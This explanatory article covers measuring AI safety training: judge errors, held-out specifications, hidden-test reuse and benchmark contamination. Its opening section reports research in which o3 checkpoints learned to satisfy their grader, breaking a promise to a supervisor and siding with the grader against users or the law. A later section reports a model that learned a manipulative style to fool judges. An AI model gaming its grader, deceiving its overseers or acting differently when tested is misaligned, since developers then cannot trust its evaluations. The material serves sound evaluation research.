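A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards, which would help it score well with many different judges. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used a four-step test to look for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. None had received safety training.

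1. Generate documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

Changing only the grader's preference would leave the result ambiguous, because a model might follow that preference on the assumption that users share it. This explanation is much less likely when the grader's preference conflicts with that of another authority.

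In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

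The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or the law. Changes were much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on some evaluations but mixed on others, and these unfinished versions may not behave like the released o3.

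A model that has learned to satisfy the judge will behave well whenever the judge rewards good behaviour, so a test scored by the same judge cannot distinguish it from a model that has learned the intended goal. Replacing the judge may not help if the model can guess what the new one rewards. This problem is closely related to models recognising when they are being tested. When the judge's preference conflicted with the user's, some models recognised the conflict as a test and chose the user's preference for that reason.

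### Incoherent answers and apparent gains

A safety score can also improve because the answers have become easier to judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. After training on ARC, a science test with single-letter answers, Qwen-4B often replied to the unsafe questions with a single letter. The safety classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

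The judge rated 27.01% of Qwen-4B's responses as harmful before fine-tuning and 48.74% afterwards. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the fine-tuned weights to preserve safety training, lowered the rate to 4.48%. But SafeLoRA can also make answers coherent again, so some of the 44-point improvement may have come from removing incoherent replies that the judge could not handle.

A judge's errors can make a model look safer when it has become more harmful. Suppose 60% of a model's replies are single letters, and the judge wrongly labels 70% of those unsafe. The judge labels the remaining replies correctly, and 10% of them are harmful. The measured harmful rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. A repair then makes every reply coherent, with 10% of them harmful. The measured rate falls to 10%, an apparent improvement of 36 percentage points, even though the share of replies that are actually harmful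 has risen from 4% to 10%.

The 4.48% result also involved a shared judge, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose that version for its low harmful rate under Llama Guard. This made little difference here, since the version they chose for its ARC accuracy had a harmful rate of 5.75%.

A different judge can give the opposite result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used SORRY-Bench's judge, which checks whether a reply complies with the request. For Llama-1B, the harmful rate often fell during training while the compliance rate rose. These judges measure different things, since a reply can address a request safely without refusing it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, alongside safety scores to help identify incoherent answers.

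Other research suggests that judges often disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges that had worked on one model's answers did worse on other models' answers.

### Networks that state the specification

Neural network verification has a similar problem when a second network forms part of the property. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a car that must slow down for stop signs. Nobody can easily write a formula for every image of a stop sign, so they train a *specification network* g to recognise one. The property for the driving network f is then

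if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can check this rule, but the rule requires nothing when g fails to detect a sign. If both networks learned from photographs without snow, both may fail to detect a snow-covered stop sign. The car then drives on without violating the rule, so the proof is correct even though the specification is wrong.

Xie and colleagues therefore say that the two networks should be trained on different datasets, and preferably differ in architecture and training settings. Suppose each network misses 5% of signs. The rule fails to detect 5% of the driving network's failures if the two networks' misses are independent, and all of them if both networks miss the same signs. Different datasets make shared misses less likely, but they can still happen because both datasets might lack images of snow.

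### Whether to share a judge

Sharing a judge keeps the definition of a safe answer the same in training and testing, so a low score is less likely to reflect a disagreement between two definitions. It also saves money. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. And if a developer has only one good judge, using a worse one in training could do more harm than sharing. Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this, because the stronger training judge left far fewer errors to exploit.

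A developer can still add a second judge for the test. A periodic test can use a few hundred replies, far fewer than training needs. If the second judge is consistently stricter, using it to score both the baseline and the trained model removes much of the effect of that strictness from the comparison. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) rescored its answers with two judges from different model families, neither of which was given the training rubric, and the improvement remained.

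Extra judges add less information than independent ones would, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the formula for equivalent independent prompts gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

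Training can also teach a model to fool judges that were not used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a small judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned a manipulative answering style that also won high scores from the larger reference judge and from GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, it beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, although its answers were not that good.

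People can check the judge by labeling a sample of replies, which avoids relying on another model. Suppose the judge passes 60% of replies before training and 90% afterwards, and people review 200 passed replies from each model. They reject 10% of the earlier passes and 30% of the later ones. The share of replies that both the judge and the reviewers accept has therefore risen from 54% to 63%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 30 points in the judge's pass rate. If the replies are independent, the 95% interval for the 9-point gain is about 3 to 15 points, counting only sampling error in the reviews.

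People should also review some replies that the judge rejected, since some of them may be good. The sample must include replies from the trained model, because a judge's accuracy can change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Reviewers make mistakes too, so at least two people should label some of the same replies to show how often they disagree.

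## How should held-out specifications be chosen and kept?

Suppose a developer discovers that a chat model helps users commit tax fraud. Training on tax fraud requests should fix the failure, but those requests can then no longer test how the model handles requests unlike its training data. If the developer leaves them out of training, the test remains usable but the model keeps helping with tax fraud. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe the same dilemma for behavioural test suites, where developers can either ignore the failures a suite reveals or train on them and risk overfitting to the cases it covers.

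Few people would want a product to keep a known fault for the sake of measurement. Developers can avoid most of the dilemma by using different models for different questions:

1. Train several trial models, leaving out different properties each time, and measure the gain on the missing ones.
2. Train the final model on every known property.
3. Test the final model on new properties that someone writes after its training has ended.

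The trial models show how well the training method transfers, but not exactly how the final model will behave. The final model trains on more properties, which could improve transfer or teach it a misleading rule. The trials also include only properties that somebody had already thought of, and the failures that nobody has thought of may be stranger.

The final model's score on known properties, measured with new prompts, shows whether training fixed the known failures. Only the test on new properties shows directly how the model handles kinds of requests it never trained on. The baseline must be tested on the same new properties, and each one can serve as a held-out test for only one round. If the final model helps with fake charity collections, for example, the developer will want to fix that too, and the next version will need a test on another new property.

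### Designing the split

The developer should divide the data by property before any training, because a random division of prompts puts every property in both the training and evaluation sets. For example, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a method for repairing the refusals of fine-tuned models, uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to fit the repair and the other 40% to score it. The paper notes that this measures generalisation within the same benchmarks, not transfer to a different kind of prompt.

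The developer has to remove every request that involves a held-out property from the training set, even if its main label is a different property, as in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment. The developer should also choose the held-out properties before seeing any results from safety training, because someone choosing afterwards can unintentionally pick properties that make the results look better. Choosing at random among properties with similar baseline scores avoids this.

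Holding out whole classes is safer than holding out single properties. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's sentiment analysis experiments, the combined score, averaged over training methods, was 86.0 on single functionalities left out of training, 78.2 on whole classes and 69.5 on whole test types. The baseline was 72.9, so the same training looks like a large improvement or a slight loss depending on how much the researchers left out.

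Someone other than the author of the training data should write the test, since people reuse their own phrases and ideas. The test author should see the policy but not the training prompts, and a third person can check the two sets for overlap. The test author should write new prompts for the trained properties as well as the held-out ones. Otherwise the two groups of prompts would differ in both property and writing style, and nobody could tell which caused a gap in scores.

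A test author who picks the most alarming prompts may produce a score that depends heavily on the judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that changing the judge moved estimates of unsafe behaviour more than changing the prompts did. The judge's effect was largest for HarmEval, whose creators had kept only prompts that an older classifier rated as highly toxic.

The developer should also avoid using the final test to choose among versions of the model. But choosing by the trained properties alone can favour a version that transfers badly, as happened with the image classifiers that Kang and colleagues trained against increasingly strong attacks. The developer should therefore use three separate groups of properties for training, choosing among versions, and the final test.

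The published report should put the trained and held-out scores side by side, with the baseline for each. It should also state who wrote the test and how many times the developer ran it. In its general advice on evaluations, AISI similarly advises describing each evaluation separately, including the effort that went into drawing out the model's abilities.

### How a hidden test wears out

Repeatedly using a test to pick the best model inflates the winning score, even if the test stays secret. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a chat model and tests each on 100 hidden prompts. Assume that every version has a true refusal rate of 80% on such prompts and that the results are independent. Chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of the 20 scores will average about 87%, although the winning version would average 80% on a fresh test. With five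 versions, the best score averages about 85%, and with 50 versions about 89%.

A larger test reduces this inflation. With 1,600 prompts, the best score among 20 versions averages only about 82%. The inflation is also smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts, because their scores then rise and fall together.

Repeatedly adjusting a model in response to holdout results can cause more overfitting than using them only to pick the best model, because each choice builds on the last. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with random data. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label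 in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on both sets, so there was none of the gap between training and holdout scores that developers normally use to detect overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, in which the developer can access the hidden data only through a program called Thresholdout.

1. The developer submits a measurement, such as a model's accuracy.
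2. The program calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two values are close, the program returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the holdout value with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

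In the noise experiment, this prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak real connection to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than most safety tests have. The theorem's formula gives about 55 million holdout examples for 100 measurements, a budget of 10, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not intended for direct use, and their own experiment used much looser ones.

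Revealing as little as possible each time is a simpler idea from the same paper, and it suits small tests better. If the keeper of a test answers only "pass" or "fail", ten answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. Suppose a fresh test would wrongly pass a bad model once in 100,000 times. After the developer has reacted to ten answers, the risk of a wrong pass on the next test is at most 1,024 times as high, or about 1%. Publishing a score to one decimal place reveals up to about ten times as much information as a single pass or fail.

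These methods protect the estimate for the kinds of prompt in the holdout set, but they can't keep a property held out once the developer starts writing training data for it.

### Hidden tests in practice

Public prompts are easy to exploit. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers overfitted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to public benchmarks. The model got strong leaderboard scores, including on medical and legal questions, but had no meaningful ability to generalise.

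The AILuminate safety benchmark therefore has several versions, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source guard classifier | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source guard classifier | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private set of judges | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private set of judges | Yes |

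MLCommons explicitly allows developers to use the offline practice test during alignment, so overlap between training and that test is intended. The online practice test, however, uses the official judges, so a developer who runs it repeatedly could learn which responses pass without seeing how the judges work.

The technical page describes the demo prompts as a random sample of the official test, but Ghosh and colleagues write that the public prompts come from the practice set. If the technical page is right, a tenth of the official prompts are public.

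MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to look for overfitting. A system that scores much better on the old official prompts than on the reserves has probably adapted to the old ones. However, this comparison can't reveal adaptation to the 12 hazard categories, because the reserves presumably share them.

The benchmark's rules forbid developers, for example, to analyse the topics within the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse questions about them selectively. Developers must also label results from retired versions of the benchmark as obsolete, and an advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested one. Developers who break the rules can be permanently banned. The rule against selective tuning will be hard to enforce, since ordinary refusal training also targets lists of hazards.

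MLCommons publishes grades for the systems it tests. To earn the highest grade, "Excellent", a system can give unsafe answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000. No system had earned it when version 1.0 appeared. Comparing each system's practice score with its official score would be more useful for measuring overlap, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Hidden prompts can also leak during the test, because an outside evaluator normally sends them to the company's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way for Google to run a test without seeing it. The model runs on the prompts inside a sealed computing environment, and cryptographic checks confirm that neither side can inspect the other's material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,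 frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased MLCommons prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The pilot shows that the arrangement works, but neither announcement gives scores, so it is unclear whether secrecy changes the results. The arrangement prevents instance overlap from leaked prompts, but it doesn't prevent property overlap or keep the test from becoming less reliable as it is reused.

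In Europe, the main official document is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, and its chairs describe it in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website as a way for providers to meet obligations under the AI Act. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the chapter requires independent outside evaluators unless the provider can't find a qualified one or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

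With outside evaluators, the tests are more likely to have a separate author, but they might still cover the properties that the company trained on. The exemption for similar models could also favour overlap. Companies can use comparable benchmark performance to help show that a model is similar, so inflating its scores by training on the tested properties could make it easier for them to avoid an outside evaluation.

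### Rewriting an exposed test

New tests are expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* puts the cost of one science benchmark with 448 expert-written questions at over $120,000, or about $270 per question. Rewriting the questions in a benchmark that models have already seen is cheaper, and the same paper examined whether doing so restores the benchmark.

The researchers took ten language models and five benchmarks that the models did not appear to have seen, then trained the models on the benchmarks. In the "mild" version they mixed the questions with 20,000 other examples, and in the "intensive" version they trained on the questions alone, three times over. They tried 20 ways of rewriting the questions and measured two things:

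- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and rewritten versions.
- *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

The table shows some of the results after intensive contamination. RepliQA asks about fictional people and places.

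| Change to the questions | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.688 |
| Translate into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| MPA, a combination of rewrites | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.957 | 0.803 |
| Write a new analytical question from the old one | 0.666 | 0.964 | – | – |

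Of the 16 methods that aimed to preserve meaning, none had significantly better resistance than the original questions on all five benchmarks. Small changes barely reduced the benefit of memorisation, and large ones often changed the test. MPA, for example, turned a general question about the voting age into one about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Translation into Chinese worked very well on RepliQA but barely helped on MMLU.

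None of the five was a refusal benchmark. Rewriting would probably help even less with refusal benchmarks, because a reworded burglary request still tests whether the model refuses burglary requests.

### Generating specifications from data

Software can also propose new properties. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used decision trees to generate rules for neural networks in computer systems. One network predicts a connection's upload speed from four earlier measurements. A rule for it requires the prediction to fall within a given range when those measurements fall within certain ranges.

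They used 60% of the data to generate rules, 10% for tuning and 30% for evaluation. Each rule comes with a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

guaranteed accuracy = observed accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

N is the number of examples, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 0.55 percentage points. Every rule passed a check of its guarantee on the evaluation data.

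This result is weaker than it sounds because the definition of accuracy counts every example outside a rule's input ranges as correct. A rule that applies to 1% of the examples and is wrong about all of them has an accuracy of 99%. For upload speeds, the generated rules applied to nearly all the evaluation examples, but only 71.9% of those examples satisfied them. Human-written rules applied to about 41% of the examples, and 89.6% of those satisfied them. AutoSpec scored 83.6 on F1, which combines correctness and coverage, compared with 54.2 for the human-written rules, but simply dividing the inputs into a grid scored 87.2.

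The formula also assumes that nobody used the data to choose the rule, but the rules came from a decision tree fitted to that same data. Dwork and colleagues studied this reuse problem. The check on fresh data avoids this problem, so it is better evidence than the formula.

Jin and colleagues then verified a network trained on the same dataset that produced the rules. The verifier still found violations, such as a predicted drop in speed after a steady rise. But these rules are not a held-out specification, because they describe patterns the network was trained to reproduce. Rules from separate data would be better, though a person would still have to decide which patterns are requirements. For example, rules generated from the replies of existing chat models would describe what those models usually do, including their mistakes.

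### A protocol for refusal training

The following plan is for a developer whose chat model policy lists 50 kinds of harmful request, in ten classes of five. The policy also has a general rule against helping people harm others. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Prompts | Author | Kinds | Harmful | Harmless but similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer's first team | 50 known | 5,000 | 5,000 |
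| Development | Developer's second team | 50 known | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Final test, known kinds | Outside author | 50 known | 500 | 500 |
| Final test, new kinds | Outside author | 40 new, in eight new classes | 400 | 400 |

1. Write down the plan, including the conditions for release. Here the model must refuse at least 90% of harmful requests of known kinds, gain at least five points on new kinds, and refuse no more than 10% of harmless prompts.
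2. Train three baseline models on ordinary data without refusals, changing only the random seed.
3. Divide the ten classes at random into five pairs. For each of two candidate training methods, train models with one pair missing, using three seeds each time. This takes 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 runs.
4. Score these models on the development prompts for the missing classes, and choose the method that transfers better without refusing too many harmless prompts.
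5. Train three final models on all 50 kinds with the chosen method, and name the one for release before testing any of them. The total is now 36 runs.
6. Ask the outside author for the final test. The 40 new kinds must break the policy's general rule without being on its list. A reviewer removes any that resemble a known kind.
7. Run the final test once on the baseline and final models.

The plan uses three automated judges from different model families. One filters the training replies, another scores the development prompts, and the third scores the final test. The development judge also scores the final test, which shows how much the result depends on the judge. Two people then label 300 of the replies, 75 for each combination of model (baseline or final) and kind (known or new). The sample includes some replies that the judge passed and some that it failed.

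Suppose the model named for release gets these results:

| Measure | Baseline | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, known kinds | 58% | 93% | +35 points |
| Harmful requests refused, new kinds | 55% | 69% | +14 points |
| Harmless requests refused, known kinds | 4% | 9% | +5 points |
| Harmless requests refused, new kinds | 3% | 7% | +4 points |

The transferred gain is 14 points, or 40% of the gain on known kinds. If the gains in the eight new classes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 22 points. Comparing this gain with those of the other two final models shows how much the random seed matters. Some of the 14 points may reflect general caution, since the model also refuses harmless requests more often.

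The model meets the conditions for release, but it still helps with 31% of the new harmful requests. The developer can now train on the 40 new kinds of request, which brings the known list to 90. The next version will need a final test with kinds that are not on that list.
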